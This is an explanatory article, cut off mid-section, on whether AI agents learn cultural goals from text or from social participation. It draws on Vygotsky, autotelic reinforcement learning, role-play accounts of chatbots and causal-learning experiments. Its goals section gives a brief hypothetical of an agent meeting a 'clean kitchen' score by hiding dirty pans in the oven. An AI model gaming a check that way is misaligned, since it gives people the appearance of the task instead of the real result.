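# Learning Cultural Goals from Text or from Social Interaction: Does the Route Matter for AI Agents?

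## What are the two routes by which an AI could acquire a cultural goal?

A cultural goal is an aim that a learner adopts from a community's practices. Examples include waiting one's turn in a queue and leaving a shared kitchen clean for the next person. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn about such goals mostly by predicting text that people wrote. A smaller line of research draws on the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who held that children's higher mental abilities begin in exchanges with other people. Researchers in this line propose that artificial agents should acquire goals similarly, by acting alongside partners who respond to them and adjust their help.

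An AI could acquire a cultural goal from text or through participation. On the text route, it learns from a fixed body of text that does not respond to its actions. On the participatory route, it acts with others, and what they do next depends on what it has just done.

Suppose two learners, either of which could be a machine, are about to move into a shared house. The first, the reader, has read a million descriptions of kitchens and house rules in cleaning rotas, tenancy agreements, advice columns and novels, but has never been in a kitchen. The second, the housemate, has read none of this, but has cooked for a year beside people who thanked it when it wiped the hob, complained when it left a pan in the sink, and showed it how to scrub off burnt rice. If asked what to do after cooking, both will say that one should clean up for whoever comes next, but it is much less obvious whether they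 have the same goal.

Education researchers have argued over a related contrast for decades. *On two metaphors for learning and the dangers of choosing just one*, an article from the late 1990s, described an acquisition metaphor, in which learning means coming to possess knowledge, and a participation metaphor, in which it means coming to take part in a practice. The article did not take a side. *Two metaphors for learning revisited* (2025) still calls both productive but credits the participation metaphor with resolving problems that the acquisition metaphor could not. The metaphors are two ways of describing any learner, whereas the two routes are different histories a learner can have. The warning against choosing just one still applies, since real learners mix the routes.

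### Goals and autotelic agents

In psychology, a goal is roughly a mental representation of a future outcome that an organism is committed to approaching or avoiding. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, adapted this definition to reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns by trial and error to act so as to collect as much reward as it can. They define a goal as a pair:

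g = (z_g, R_g)

Here z_g is a compact representation of the outcome, and R_g is a goal-achievement function that scores progress given what is happening. The agent also needs a policy, a function that picks the next action based on the current situation and z_g.

For the kitchen, z_g might be a numerical encoding of the sentence "the kitchen is clean for the next person", and R_g might return 1 when the counters are clear and the sink is empty, and 0 otherwise. That is a bad scoring rule, because an agent could satisfy it by hiding the dirty pans in the oven. A better R_g would have to track what the next cook needs, which is the part of the goal that comes from living with other people. Two agents can therefore share the same z_g, and produce the same sentence on request, while judging success quite differently. Colas and colleagues make the general point that a goal gets its meaning from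 the achievement function and the policy, and they compare the encoding to a map.

An encoding and a scoring function do not amount to commitment, because an agent can store both for a goal that it never selects. Similarly, a person can know what the monks in a silent monastery are aiming at and still go on chatting. Language models can describe almost any goal that people have written about, but being able to describe a goal does not mean they have it.

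In ordinary reinforcement learning, engineers write a single reward function. In the multi-goal version, they write a set of goals and assign them to the agent. An autotelic agent, from the Greek *auto* (self) and *telos* (end), generates and selects its own goals, learns to reach them and scores its own progress. Designers get this behaviour by building in intrinsic motivations, such as a reward for getting better at the goals the agent has set itself. None of this makes the goals cultural. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2022) observe in *Language and Culture Internalisation for Human-Like Autotelic AI* that existing autotelic agents' goals mostly consist of matching a target stimulus, and often stay within the range of effects the agent has already experienced. Such a robot, alone in a kitchen, might well discover that it can open drawers and stack plates, but it is hard to see how it would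 come up with a goal that takes into account the next person to use the kitchen.

### The training stages of a language model

Developers train a language model in stages, and the two routes do not line up with the stages perfectly. Pretraining comes first and is by far the largest. The model takes in a stretch of existing text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters so that the token which actually came next becomes more probable. For a text made up of tokens x_1 to x_T, pretraining reduces the loss

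L = −Σ_t log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

where p is the probability that the model gave to the actual next token.

Midtraining is a shorter stage of text prediction on selected documents. The term has no standard definition, but *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines it as any phase between pretraining and post-training. The data are typically more specialized (code, mathematics, instructions with answers), with general text mixed in. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also describes it as a bridge between the two stages, one that strengthens particular abilities while preserving general ones.

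Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant or agent, usually through a combination of methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers. In preference tuning, it learns from pairs of answers to the same request, one marked as better. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

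Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, gives a sense of how training divides between text prediction and post-training, because its developers published every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, 100 billion of midtraining, and another 50 or 100 billion, depending on model size, to extend the length of text the model can handle. For the larger model, text prediction took about 47 of the roughly 56 days from the start of training to the evaluation of the finished model, and post-training took the other nine.

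The order of post-training stages varies. According to *Represented but misread* (2026), the developers of OLMo 2 put reinforcement learning last, while those of Apertus 1.5, another open model, put it straight after supervised fine-tuning. One version of Olmo 3 skips supervised fine-tuning. The route depends on the training method, not the name of the stage. Supervised fine-tuning is part of post-training but still belongs to the text route, because the example answers stay the same whatever the model does. Preference tuning on pairs collected in advance belongs to the text route for the same reason. Participation of any kind can begin only when the model's own output changes the feedback it receives.

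### Five features of participation

"Taking part" combines several things that a learner could in principle get separately. *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* (Sigaud, Akakzia et al., 2021) reviews research on how children learn from tutors and lists nineteen properties of the learner, the tutor and their exchange. Five features, which partly overlap with that list, are enough to distinguish the reader from the housemate.

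The learner acts, as the housemate does when frying, spilling and wiping. Acting can occur without the other features, since someone who cooks alone in a holiday cabin also acts, but nobody is there to respond.

The response depends on the act, a relationship psychologists call contingency. The people in the house thank the housemate for a clean hob and grumble about a dirty one. If a companion cheerfully says "thanks" every evening without looking up, the response isn't contingent. A fridge that beeps when its door stays open provides contingency but little else.

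In scaffolding, the helper fits help to the learner's competence and withdraws it as that competence grows. Sigaud and colleagues describe a tutor who helps with what the learner cannot yet manage and otherwise leaves the learner to do as much as possible alone. For example, an experienced cook might scrub the oven while a newcomer does the counters, then hand over the oven too a month later. The zone of proximal development is Vygotsky's name for the range of tasks that a learner can do with help but not yet alone. A companion who scolds newcomers and experienced people in the same way is responding contingently but not scaffolding.

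Both parties attend to the same situation. "Not like that, use the other side" teaches something only if both people are looking at the same sponge. A landlord who answers emails about the kitchen from another city may respond to exactly what the tenant did and give advice at the right level, but the two of them are not looking at the same thing.

Finally, the partner holds the learner to account. People in a shared house expect an explanation for a dirty pan, and they accept some excuses and reject others, whereas no one has to explain anything to the fridge. The nearest item on the checklist is motivation regulation, in which the tutor draws a child into a task, keeps the child on course and prevents frustration. A tutor can do all of that without holding the child to account.

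Di Paolo and De Jaegher (2012) define social interaction more strictly in *The interactive brain hypothesis*, as requiring two or more autonomous agents who mutually regulate the exchange between them. By that standard, a language model and a program that scores its answers do not interact socially, even though the score depends on the answer.

Pretraining has none of the five features. In the loss given earlier, the model's output enters only through p. The text is fixed in advance, so the next token is the same however badly the model predicted the last one. The loss does respond to the model, in that a worse prediction brings a larger correction, but the correction depends on how far the prediction was from what some writer wrote, not on how the model behaved toward anyone. Nobody chooses the next sentence to suit the model's current ability, looks at a pan together with it, or expects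 it to explain itself.

Midtraining is slightly closer to tutoring in one respect, because developers can fit the material to the learner. Ettinger and colleagues used feedback loops to try out individual data sources, then tested how candidate mixtures affected the model. However, they fitted a mixture of 100 billion tokens to overall test results, whereas a tutor fits a hint to one clumsy attempt.

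Pretraining does supply descriptions of all five features. Parenting manuals, advice columns and novels are full of people who try something, get thanked or corrected, and have to explain themselves. Colas and colleagues (2022) liken books, films and the internet to "a thousand virtual social partners". The comparison is partly right. A model can learn the pattern of contingency from text alone, for example that thanks tend to follow clean hobs and complaints tend to follow dirty pans, but all the responses it reads about were directed at someone else.

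### Three outcomes that can come apart

How much this difference matters depends on whether the learner is supposed to acquire an internalized, grounded or autonomous goal. An internalized goal guides the agent without outside prompting, including in new settings and under pressure to act against it. A grounded goal is connected in its content to the things, situations or practices it is about. An autonomous goal is one the agent holds as a self-governing agent, which requires more than pursuing it without supervision.

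A text-only assistant that helps people run shared houses might bring up cleaning for the next person unprompted, do so for boats and laboratories as readily as for flats, and persist when users tell it not to bother. It would then have internalized the goal by the working definition. But it might still be unable to tell a greasy hob from a clean one when connected to a camera, and its developers might have trained the goal into it so firmly that it cannot examine the goal or give it up. A kitchen robot could have a goal that is only grounded, if it recognizes grease and knows which pans the next cook will reach for but cleans only on command.

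An autonomous goal without the other two is easier to picture in a person. Someone reads a monastery's rule about leaving the scullery in order, thinks it over, and adopts it as her own principle. But she doesn't know what a scullery is, and she forgets the rule on the first busy evening. The example is contrived, and perhaps a goal so easily forgotten was never fully hers, but the working definition doesn't rule it out.

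Researchers on autotelic agents often use "autonomous" for something weaker than self-government. Sigaud and colleagues begin with the word's Greek roots, which mean deciding on one's own rules, but then equate autonomy with being autotelic. They want a kind of autonomy that leaves room for teaching, because an agent that decided everything without regard to anyone's needs would be useless and perhaps dangerous. In 2022 Colas and colleagues did not call agents autonomous if they still needed outside language when in use. A robot could pass both tests by generating a thousand goals at random, picking "clean kitchen" and pursuing it unaided, without holding that goal in a self-governing way.

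### Useful or necessary?

A claim that participation matters for one of these outcomes can mean either that it is useful or that it is necessary. Participation is useful if it makes the outcome more likely, faster or more complete, and necessary if no learner reaches the outcome without it.

Di Paolo and De Jaegher make a similar distinction using the example of a jigsaw puzzle. Contextual factors, such as better lighting, affect how efficiently a person solves it. Enabling factors are those without which the person could not solve it at all. Some enabling factors operate at the time, such as eyesight that can distinguish shapes and colours, while others lie in the past, such as having once learned to handle the pieces. Past factors are easy to overlook in the kitchen, where the housemate may clean up today with nobody watching but have acquired the goal through last year's thanks and complaints.

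An earlier article, *Can social interaction constitute social cognition?*, adds the possibility that interaction is constitutive, meaning it is part of the thing to be explained. For example, interaction is part of agreeing with others whose turn it is to clean, which no one can do alone. If being answerable to other people were part of having a cultural goal, participation would be necessary by definition, and no experiment on training data could show otherwise.

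Evidence that participation is useful may not show that it is causally necessary. If housemates clean up more reliably than readers do, participation is useful, but it may not be necessary, because more text or different text might have closed the gap. A single reader that plainly has the outcome is enough to refute causal necessity.

Sigaud and colleagues write only that social interactions "might" be necessary for sophisticated forms of intelligence. Colas and colleagues (2022) go further in one place, describing cultural norms and values as impossible to learn in social isolation. But they also count books and the internet among the cultural sources a learner can draw on, so lacking a tutor does not by itself make a learner isolated. Elsewhere they suggest that mere exposure to culture might not be enough for truly autonomous social learners, and that designers may have to build in mechanisms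 such as joint intentionality, the capacity to pursue an aim together with someone else. This adds a third option, since if text alone falls short, the learner could be missing something in its design rather than a history of social interaction.

Social interaction may also be necessary for one kind of learner but not for another. Even if children need a partner to learn the kitchen rule, a language model might not, because it has read far more descriptions of kitchens than any child has.

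## What can a system learn about goals from text alone?

Pretraining rewards a language model for predicting the next token, not for caring about what the text describes or being right about it. How much a model can learn about goals this way depends on how much it must understand people's aims to predict their writing.

### Why prediction rewards modelling what people want

A novel might contain the line "Maya's flatmate was bringing his parents home at six, so at half past five she started to". A model that has learned only which verbs tend to follow "started to" might give "scrub" a probability of 0.01. A model that has also learned that people like to make a good impression on visitors might give it 0.2. If the next word is "scrub", the loss for that token is −log 0.01, or about 4.6, for the first model and −log 0.2, or about 1.6, for the second. Nobody labels Maya's aim for the model,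 but over billions of sentences like this one, a model that keeps track of aims predicts better than one that doesn't.

The ideal prediction is a sum over the aims that the writer or character might have:

p(next token | text so far) = Σ_g p(next token | g, text so far) × p(g | text so far)

The last factor is the probability of aim g given the text so far, and the factor before it is the probability that someone with that aim would continue with that token. A language model doesn't have to compute this sum explicitly, because training scores only the left-hand side. But a model that predicts well must give roughly the same probabilities as the sum.

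In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) describes text as the product of an intention to communicate, which writers form from their beliefs and desires. A language model is trained only on the text, pooled from a vast number of writers who disagree with one another. Andreas argues that most individual documents are coherent even though the pool is not, so working out what sort of person is writing helps to predict the rest of the document.

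To illustrate this, Andreas built an artificial encyclopedia with three types of author. Some believed one set of propositions, some believed another, and some believed everything in both sets, contradictions included. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each, removed any sign of who had written them, and trained a small neural network to predict the text. Of the articles the network then wrote, 31% were consistent with the first type of author, 33% with the second, and the remaining 36% only with the third. A simple classifier applied to the network's internal state at the fifth token identified which type of author had written a new article 98% of the time. The state also affected what the network wrote. When Andreas set it to the average for the first type of author, 89% of the output matched that author's beliefs.

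The encyclopedia deals with beliefs, and its writers have no goal beyond listing them. Andreas also reviews experiments closer to real goals. In 2017, Radford and two colleagues trained a network on the text of 82 million Amazon product reviews, without the star ratings. One unit in the network tracked whether the reviewer was praising or criticizing the product, and it predicted with 92% accuracy whether a rating was positive or negative. Setting the unit to a high or low value changed the tone of the reviews that the network wrote. Praising a product is a modest goal, but it is something the reviewer set out to do.

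Another experiment used TruthfulQA, a set of questions for which the most common answer on the internet is wrong. With a standard prompt, a language model answered about 38% of them truthfully. When the prompt attributed the answers to a Professor Smith, who wanted to be truthful and had thought carefully, the figure rose to 58%. When the prompt contained conspiracy theories, it fell below 20%. None of the prompts contained any of the answers. Andreas takes this to mean that the model can simulate an author who wants to inform people. Another possibility is that careful-sounding prose tends to appear near correct answers in the training text, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations very well. Andreas is cautious about all these findings and describes them as narrow slices of belief and desire that are useful for particular tasks. The models date from 2022 or earlier.

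### Knowing about a goal, playing it and pursuing it

By reading all this text, a model might learn that people have a certain goal, become able to play a character who has it, or acquire a disposition to pursue it.

A model with knowledge of the kitchen goal can describe what housemates expect of each other and predict who will be annoyed about the pan in the sink. A model that can play a considerate housemate can also write that character's dialogue and make sensible choices for them in a situation that no novel covers, such as sharing a kitchen on a submarine. A model with the disposition leaves the kitchen clean when it controls a robot arm and has plenty of other things to do, even though nobody has told it to play a considerate housemate.

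The argument from prediction gives good reason to expect a model to know about people's goals. It also supports the ability to play a considerate housemate, because a model produces text by sampling from its own predictions, and writing as such a person mostly requires predicting what they would write. It gives little support for a disposition to act considerately. Novels and advice columns also describe people who leave a burnt pan soaking for a week, and predicting what they will say requires a grasp of their goals too. Next-token training rewards accurate predictions about tidy and untidy people alike, in proportion to how often each appears in the text. Andreas makes much the same point about the encyclopedia network, which is not itself an author of any type, although an experimenter can easily make it write like one.

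In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) explain chatbots in terms of this ability to play characters. They focus on the base model, which has been pretrained but not post-trained. Developers can turn it into a chatbot by starting the conversation with a hidden preamble that describes a helpful assistant and gives some sample dialogue. The model then continues the script, and the most plausible continuation is whatever such an assistant would say next. Shanahan and colleagues compare the model to an improviser because it has not studied a part in advance. At each point it can still play any of the characters that fit the conversation so far, and each new sentence narrows the range.

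They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person who says "I've thought of an object" has normally thought of one, but a chatbot that says so has usually not settled on anything and gives answers that are consistent with its earlier ones. One can check this by having the chatbot generate its final reveal a second time. Sometimes it names a different object that also fits all the earlier answers. The same test works for motives. If a base model playing a housemate says it wiped the hob out of respect for the others, and on a second attempt says it did so to avoid a row, then neither motive was there before the model wrote it down.

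Shanahan and colleagues conclude that the underlying model has no beliefs, preferences or goals of its own, and that a chatbot is "role-play all the way down". *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) points out that this framing also lets people apply human terms to models with some impunity.

The game is weaker evidence about the systems that people use now. Shanahan and colleagues mention that a chatbot could commit to an object by writing it down in hidden notes at the start, and many current models write at length before they answer. Post-training also makes some characters far more likely than others. Shanahan and colleagues admit that once a chatbot can send email, the distinction between playing an agent that acts for itself and being one "starts to look a little moot". If a system plays the considerate housemate in every conversation, even when users try to talk it out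 of the part, then saying that it is only playing does little to help anyone predict what it will do. Experiments can test whether changing the training documents can produce that kind of stability.

### Transmission and invention

Some psychologists and social scientists think it is a mistake to ask what a language model wants. Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Imitation versus Innovation*, argued that large models are cultural technologies, comparable to writing, print, libraries and internet search. Shalizi (2025) defines a cultural technology as one that changes how culture passes from one mind to another, which always happens through some external form, such as speech or a diagram. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, also compare the models to markets and bureaucracies, which compress what huge numbers of people know into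 something that others can use. In their example, a person who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is dealing, through a machine, with thousands of earlier applicants. They contrast these technologies with intelligent agents such as humans and other animals, which act on a changing world, revise their ideas about it, and "design novel goals".

This view is less damaging to the text route than it may seem, because someone can take on a cultural goal without inventing anything, as a newcomer does when adopting the house rule about the hob. If large models are as good at transmission as Yiu and colleagues say, text should be a good way to pass on the content of cultural goals, regardless of who ends up holding them.

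But adopting a goal differs from copying what people do. Yiu and colleagues point out that children tend to copy what a person was trying to do and leave out the failed attempts. A child who watches someone scrub a pan, drop the sponge and scrub again usually learns to scrub without copying the drop. Yiu and colleagues left open whether models imitate in the same way. Pursuing a goal in an unfamiliar kitchen also takes some invention, such as finding something else to scrub with when there is no sponge.

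Yiu and colleagues tested this kind of invention. In one problem, somebody has to hold a hot cup of coffee without a cardboard sleeve, and can choose between a coffee lid, a plant pot and a succulent. People associate the lid with the sleeve, but only the plant pot would work. The 42 children, aged three to seven, chose the useful object 85.2% of the time, and the 30 adults 95.7% of the time. Five language models, including gpt-3.5-turbo and an early version of Claude, were almost as good as people at saying which objects go together. But they were much worse than the children at finding the useful one, and tended to choose the lid.

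A second line of experiments used a virtual machine that lights up when certain blocks, called blickets, are on it. Children as young as four worked out which blocks were blickets by experimenting freely. Language models given a written account of what the children had done and seen struggled to work out how the machine operated. The comparison is a little unfair, because only the children could choose their experiments.

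These models are several generations old, and their scores are not evidence about what the models of 2026 can do. The 2023 paper allows for improvement in its subtitle, which refers to what models cannot do "(yet)". More recent statements of the view do not rest on new tests of this kind. *AI as Social Technology*, a 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Farrell and Shalizi, relies on a statistical argument. Training a model to do well on average means accepting worse performance in rare situations in exchange for better performance in common ones, so models should do worse with "anything genuinely novel". This is a reason to expect a gap between common and novel cases, but it doesn't establish how well a model will do on the novel ones. A model could improve enormously at both while the gap remained.

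Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, keep the idea of a cultural technology but no longer treat models as mere transmitters. The 2026 review, which shares Evans as a co-author with the 2025 article, describes the same model as an instrument for reading a culture and as a new actor that is rewriting it, and acknowledges some tension between its commitments. It also cites 2024 work in which researchers simulated political partisans using a model trained on text from an earlier period. The simulation could forecast arguments and attitudes of real partisans in later crises. The model was imitating how certain people think, but those people had not yet written about the crises, so it had nothing to copy directly. Someone who imitates another person's aims well enough will say new things in new situations, which makes the line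 between imitation and innovation harder to draw than the 2023 experiments suggest.

It is also hard to attribute a current system's inventions to text alone. Developers now add a good deal of reinforcement learning to text prediction, so an invention shows that the whole training process can lead to innovation, but not that learning from text was enough. The claim that language models imitate without innovating described some 2023 models fairly well on some tasks. Extending it to models in 2026 generally would require new tests, and testing whether it holds for learning from text alone would require models with no other training.

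The goals a model learns from text are also mostly those of people who write a lot. Andreas notes that English dominates the training data of the best models, and expects inferences about a writer's state of mind to be weaker, or absent, in languages with less text. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay makes a similar point about small groups and people who are less well represented in the training data. A household's kitchen rules don't enter the training data if nobody writes them down, even if the household follows them strictly.

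### What observing without acting leaves out

A model that has mostly learned from other people's choices faces a further problem when it starts to make its own. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) works out the mathematics of this problem for systems that learn by predicting sequences.

Suppose a host is cooking for a guest who wants either meat or lentils. Each taste has a prior probability of 1/2. The host knows the guest's taste and serves the right dish 90% of the time. A learner watches but can't see the taste. Writing T for the taste and A for the dish that arrives,

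P(T = meat) = 0.5
P(A = meat | T = meat) = 0.9
P(A = meat | T = lentils) = 0.1

When the learner sees the host serve meat, Bayes' rule gives

P(T = meat | A = meat) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9

This conclusion is right because the host chose meat based on what the host knew, so the choice is evidence about the guest. A learner whose only task is to predict how the evening will go can keep reasoning this way indefinitely.

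Now the host falls ill and the learner has to serve. It doesn't know the guest's taste, so its best imitation of the host is to serve meat half the time and lentils half the time. Suppose it happens to serve meat. Its choice had nothing to do with what the guest wants, so it should believe exactly what it believed before:

P(T = meat | do(A = meat)) = 0.5

The "do" marks an intervention, which is an action set from outside rather than one that comes about in the usual way. An intervention removes the factor P(A | T) from the calculation because the choice of dish no longer depends on the guest's taste. Conditioning on an action keeps the factor, and the learner was right to condition on the host's action.

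A learner that has only ever predicted sequences may not make this distinction. If it treats its own serving of meat as it treated the host's, it concludes that there is a 0.9 probability that the guest wants meat. The following week it will serve meat again with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If it does, its confidence rises to about 0.988, and after a third plate of meat to about 0.999. The guest has said nothing during these meals, and half of all such guests wanted lentils.

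Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion. In one simulation, an imitator copied an expert who knew which of five slot machines paid out most often and chose it 60% of the time. The report shows three runs of twenty rounds for each of two kinds of imitator. The first treated its own past choices as evidence and got stuck on a bad machine in two of its runs. The second treated them as interventions, tried more machines early on, and was mostly playing the best one by the end of every run.

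Feedback can correct the delusion if it is clear enough. If guests always finish a dish they wanted and never finish one they didn't, one plate of leftovers corrects even the deluded learner. But suppose guests are polite, and finish a dish they wanted 60% of the time and one they didn't want 40% of the time. The learner serves meat, and the guest leaves some. A learner that treats its serving as an intervention now thinks the guest wants meat with probability 0.4, while the deluded learner still puts the probability at about 0.86. Ortega and colleagues point out more generally that the mistake matters little when observations reveal a lot about the hidden factor, but can matter a great deal when they are ambiguous.

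Language models can make the same mistake because their own words become part of their input. In pretraining, every sentence came from a writer who may have known things the model didn't, but in a conversation many sentences come from the model itself. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food chatbot that says the menu has cheeseburgers, accepts the correction that it has tacos instead, and then says cheeseburgers again when the customer repeats the question.

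Their remedy is for the learner to choose a dish itself and for the host to say afterwards what the right choice would have been. Training then penalizes the learner for giving too low a probability to the dish the host named. The host has to be present and respond to situations the learner creates, so the remedy relies on contingency, one of the features of participation. Recordings cannot easily replace the host. If the recorded host served lentils and the learner picks meat, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next, and another recording that begins with meat may well involve a different guest. More recordings do not solve this, and Ortega and colleagues describe the general case as an open problem that requires some assumptions about the hidden factor.

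This is a strong argument for participation, but it depends on the guest's taste being hidden from the learner. If the learner can observe the guest's taste, conditioning and intervening lead to the same prediction. People who write about dinners often reveal it, for instance by saying that the guest gave up meat years ago. Text that states people's reasons gives a reader much of the information that a silent recording leaves out.

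### Learning to experiment by imitation

In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) asked whether an agent could learn to do new experiments just by studying records of old ones, and found that imitation can teach an agent more than the host example might suggest.

Their simplest environment has five variables, A to E, some of which influence others. Every episode has a new pattern of influences. An expert program first sets each variable in turn to a high or low value and observes what else changes. It then receives the goal of making one variable as large as possible, and takes the best action given what it has observed. The learning agent never acts during training. It adjusts its parameters to make the expert's recorded actions more probable, much as a language model does with tokens.

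Lampinen and colleagues excluded from the training data every pattern in which D influences E, directly or through other variables, which left 1,277 possible patterns of influence. They then let the agent act for the first time, in episodes where D did influence E and the goal was to increase E. The agent ran its experiments, discovered a link that had never appeared in its training, and used it to get close to the best possible reward. Its choices matched the expert strategy more closely than any of the simpler strategies the researchers compared, such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value so far or picking the variable that correlated most strongly with E.

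In further tests, agents that could only watch the variables, without setting them, did much worse, although watching still helped. Agents trained on 428 patterns instead of 1,277 handled new patterns less well, and those trained on 195 did poorly. Agents trained on linear relationships still earned over 75% of the best possible reward when the relationships became nonlinear. In another version, with ten variables and a cue marking five of them as relevant, agents learned to experiment on only those five, even for combinations that had never appeared in training.

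In a harder environment, the agent saw images of objects that differed in colour, shape and texture. In each episode, it earned a reward for picking the object that was unique in one of these features, but it wasn't told which feature. It could experiment by changing objects with a wand, for example by making one object the only square and seeing whether picking it earned the reward. During training, the agent also had to predict short written explanations, such as a statement that shape was the correct feature. Agents learned and generalized less readily without the explanations.

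Explanations helped even when the examples alone were ambiguous. In one version, the rewarded object was always unique in colour, shape and texture together, so the rewards did not show which feature mattered. Agents that had learned to predict explanations about shape later chose by shape when the unique colour, shape and texture belonged to different objects, and agents that had learned from explanations about texture chose by texture.

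The final experiment used Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only on next-token prediction. The researchers turned the wand game into text and put four worked examples in the prompt. Only two of the three features were ever correct in these examples, and the model then had to play a game in which the third was correct. It succeeded only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning. Prompt selection helped the model, as the researchers sampled ten candidate prompts for each condition and kept the one that worked best on twenty practice games with the two familiar features. If the expert in the examples stopped experimenting once it had found the answer, the model did far worse when texture was the new feature, because texture came last in the expert's order and no example showed anyone trying it.

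Lampinen and colleagues present their results as complementing those of Ortega and colleagues. The results differ largely because of what the recorded experts knew. The host already knew the guest's taste, so the recordings never showed anyone finding it out, whereas the experts in the causal experiments were recorded finding out how the variables were connected. A learner could get more from watching a host who serves meat one week and lentils the next, and compares how much is left on the plates, than from watching one who already knows. Lampinen and colleagues note that text is full of such records, including scientific papers and accounts of people debugging programs, which give readers the results of experiments that others ran.

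This also complicates the blicket findings that Yiu and colleagues reported for language models and agents trained by imitation. The agents in the later work also learned by imitation, but from experts who experimented systematically across more than a thousand patterns of cause and effect. Whether a passive learner can make discoveries seems to depend heavily on whether its training data include examples of people making them.

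Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that their causal systems were small and had no feedback loops, and that their agents had only a few possible actions, all suited to the task. They expect agents with some active training to end up with more robust strategies, and they don't claim that passive learning is as good as active learning. Confounding, in which a hidden factor influences both an action and its outcome, also remains a problem for passive learners, as it is for human scientists.

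For cultural goals, the most useful of these results may be that a system can learn by reading how to learn from other people's responses. A system that has read enough about considerate hosts could try something in a new kitchen, see how people react and adjust. It would still need to be able to act in the kitchen, since agents that could not intervene at test time did badly. It would also need a reason to pursue the goal, which the experiments supplied. In those with five variables, the environment specified which variable to increase, and in the wand game the rules rewarded choosing the right object. The agents learned how to reach goals that someone else had set, and never had to decide whether a goal was worth adopting.

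## What do Vygotskian proposals add to exposure?

The agents that learned by imitation to experiment could work out how to reach a goal, but someone else had always chosen the goal. Vygotskian proposals in AI are about how a learner could take over goals from a partner, practise them alone and eventually come up with more goals of the same kind. They draw on Vygotsky's account of how children develop.

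### From other people to the child

Vygotsky wrote that "every function in the child's cultural development appears twice", first between people and later within the child (reproduced in *Quotations from Vygotsky*, 2012). By functions he meant mental abilities such as attention, memory and thought. Suppose a father asks his four-year-old after every meal, "What do we do with our plates?" and she carries hers to the sink. They are remembering together, because he keeps the aim in mind and she does the carrying. A few months later, she asks herself the question and takes her plate to the sink while he is on the phone.

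In *The Problem of the Cultural Development of the Child*, Vygotsky held that children master cultural ways of behaving and reasoning as well as individual items of cultural experience. The girl has learned where plates go, which a picture book could have taught her. She has also learned to control her own behaviour by asking herself a question at the right moment. A book can contain that question, but on Vygotsky's account the question becomes a means of self-control because someone else first used it to guide her.

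Michael Cole and Sylvia Scribner, in their introduction to Vygotsky's *Mind in Society* (1978), trace part of this view to Friedrich Engels, who thought that people change themselves when they use tools to change nature. Vygotsky extended the idea from tools to signs, such as language, writing and numbers. Societies develop these signs over history, and internalizing them changes how children behave.

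The change is easiest to follow in speech. In their 2022 proposal, Colas and colleagues describe how caretakers encourage children, direct their attention, explain things and suggest plans. Children then start to say such things aloud to themselves, which psychologists call private speech. The psychologist Jean Piaget had already noticed children narrating what they were doing, but Vygotsky argued that they were also using speech to plan and set goals. Sigaud and colleagues note that children plan aloud more when a task gets harder. Over time, private speech becomes shorter and quieter until it turns into silent inner speech. The girl's "What do we do with our plates?" might shorten to "plates" before she stops saying it aloud.

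Colas and colleagues interpret this as building an internal model of the partner that can guide the learner when the partner is away. As evidence that language supports thinking, they mention that the ability to say phrases such as "at the left of the blue wall" predicts how well people navigate such places, and that adults seem to do worse when a speaking task interferes with their inner speech. Neither finding shows that the language had to come from a responsive partner.

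Vygotsky developed the zone of proximal development in the last few years of his life and left it unfinished. He used it to argue against judging children only by what they can do alone. Two children might both fail to load a dishwasher by themselves, but one can do it with a few hints while the other still can't. A test of unaided performance would give them the same score.

### Scaffolding

Wood, Bruner and Ross (1976), not Vygotsky, introduced the term "scaffolding". They used it in *The role of tutoring in problem solving* to describe how a tutor helped 30 young children build a pyramid out of wooden blocks. According to Hendrick's *We Need to Talk About Scaffolding*, the paper did not cite Vygotsky, and educators only later connected scaffolding with his zone of proximal development.

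*Scaffolding Principles (by Bruner and his colleagues)* lists six things the tutor does. For example, someone teaching a child to wash a pan gets the child interested in the pan, simplifies the job (perhaps by rinsing off the worst of the grease first), and keeps the child at it when something else is distracting. The tutor also points out the patch the child has missed, controls frustration, and demonstrates a good scrub. Getting the child interested, keeping the child going and controlling frustration are about motivation. In the block task, the tutor used them to draw children away from their own goals and towards building the pyramid.

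Sigaud and colleagues also take from the 1976 paper that a tutor needs a theory of both the task and the particular learner, because the same hint can be useless to one child and decisive for another. They add that none of the 30 children copied the tutor blindly. The children imitated only actions they could already perform fairly well, so a demonstration mostly showed them which step came next. Often the tutor was showing a child a cleaner version of something the child had just tried.

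A fixed text can do some of this. A good cookbook simplifies the task, marks the critical features and demonstrates the ideal result. But it can't show a reader a corrected version of his own failed attempt. It also isn't obvious when a tutor should give such help, or how much. Hendrick reports a 2025 replication with 285 children in which the best-known rule, giving more help after failure and less after success, had no measurable benefit.

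### Extractive and productive models

In 2022, Colas and colleagues proposed a three-part architecture for artificial agents based on Vygotsky's account. The first part is social input. While the agent acts, others describe what it is doing, give it instructions, explain things or offer advice.

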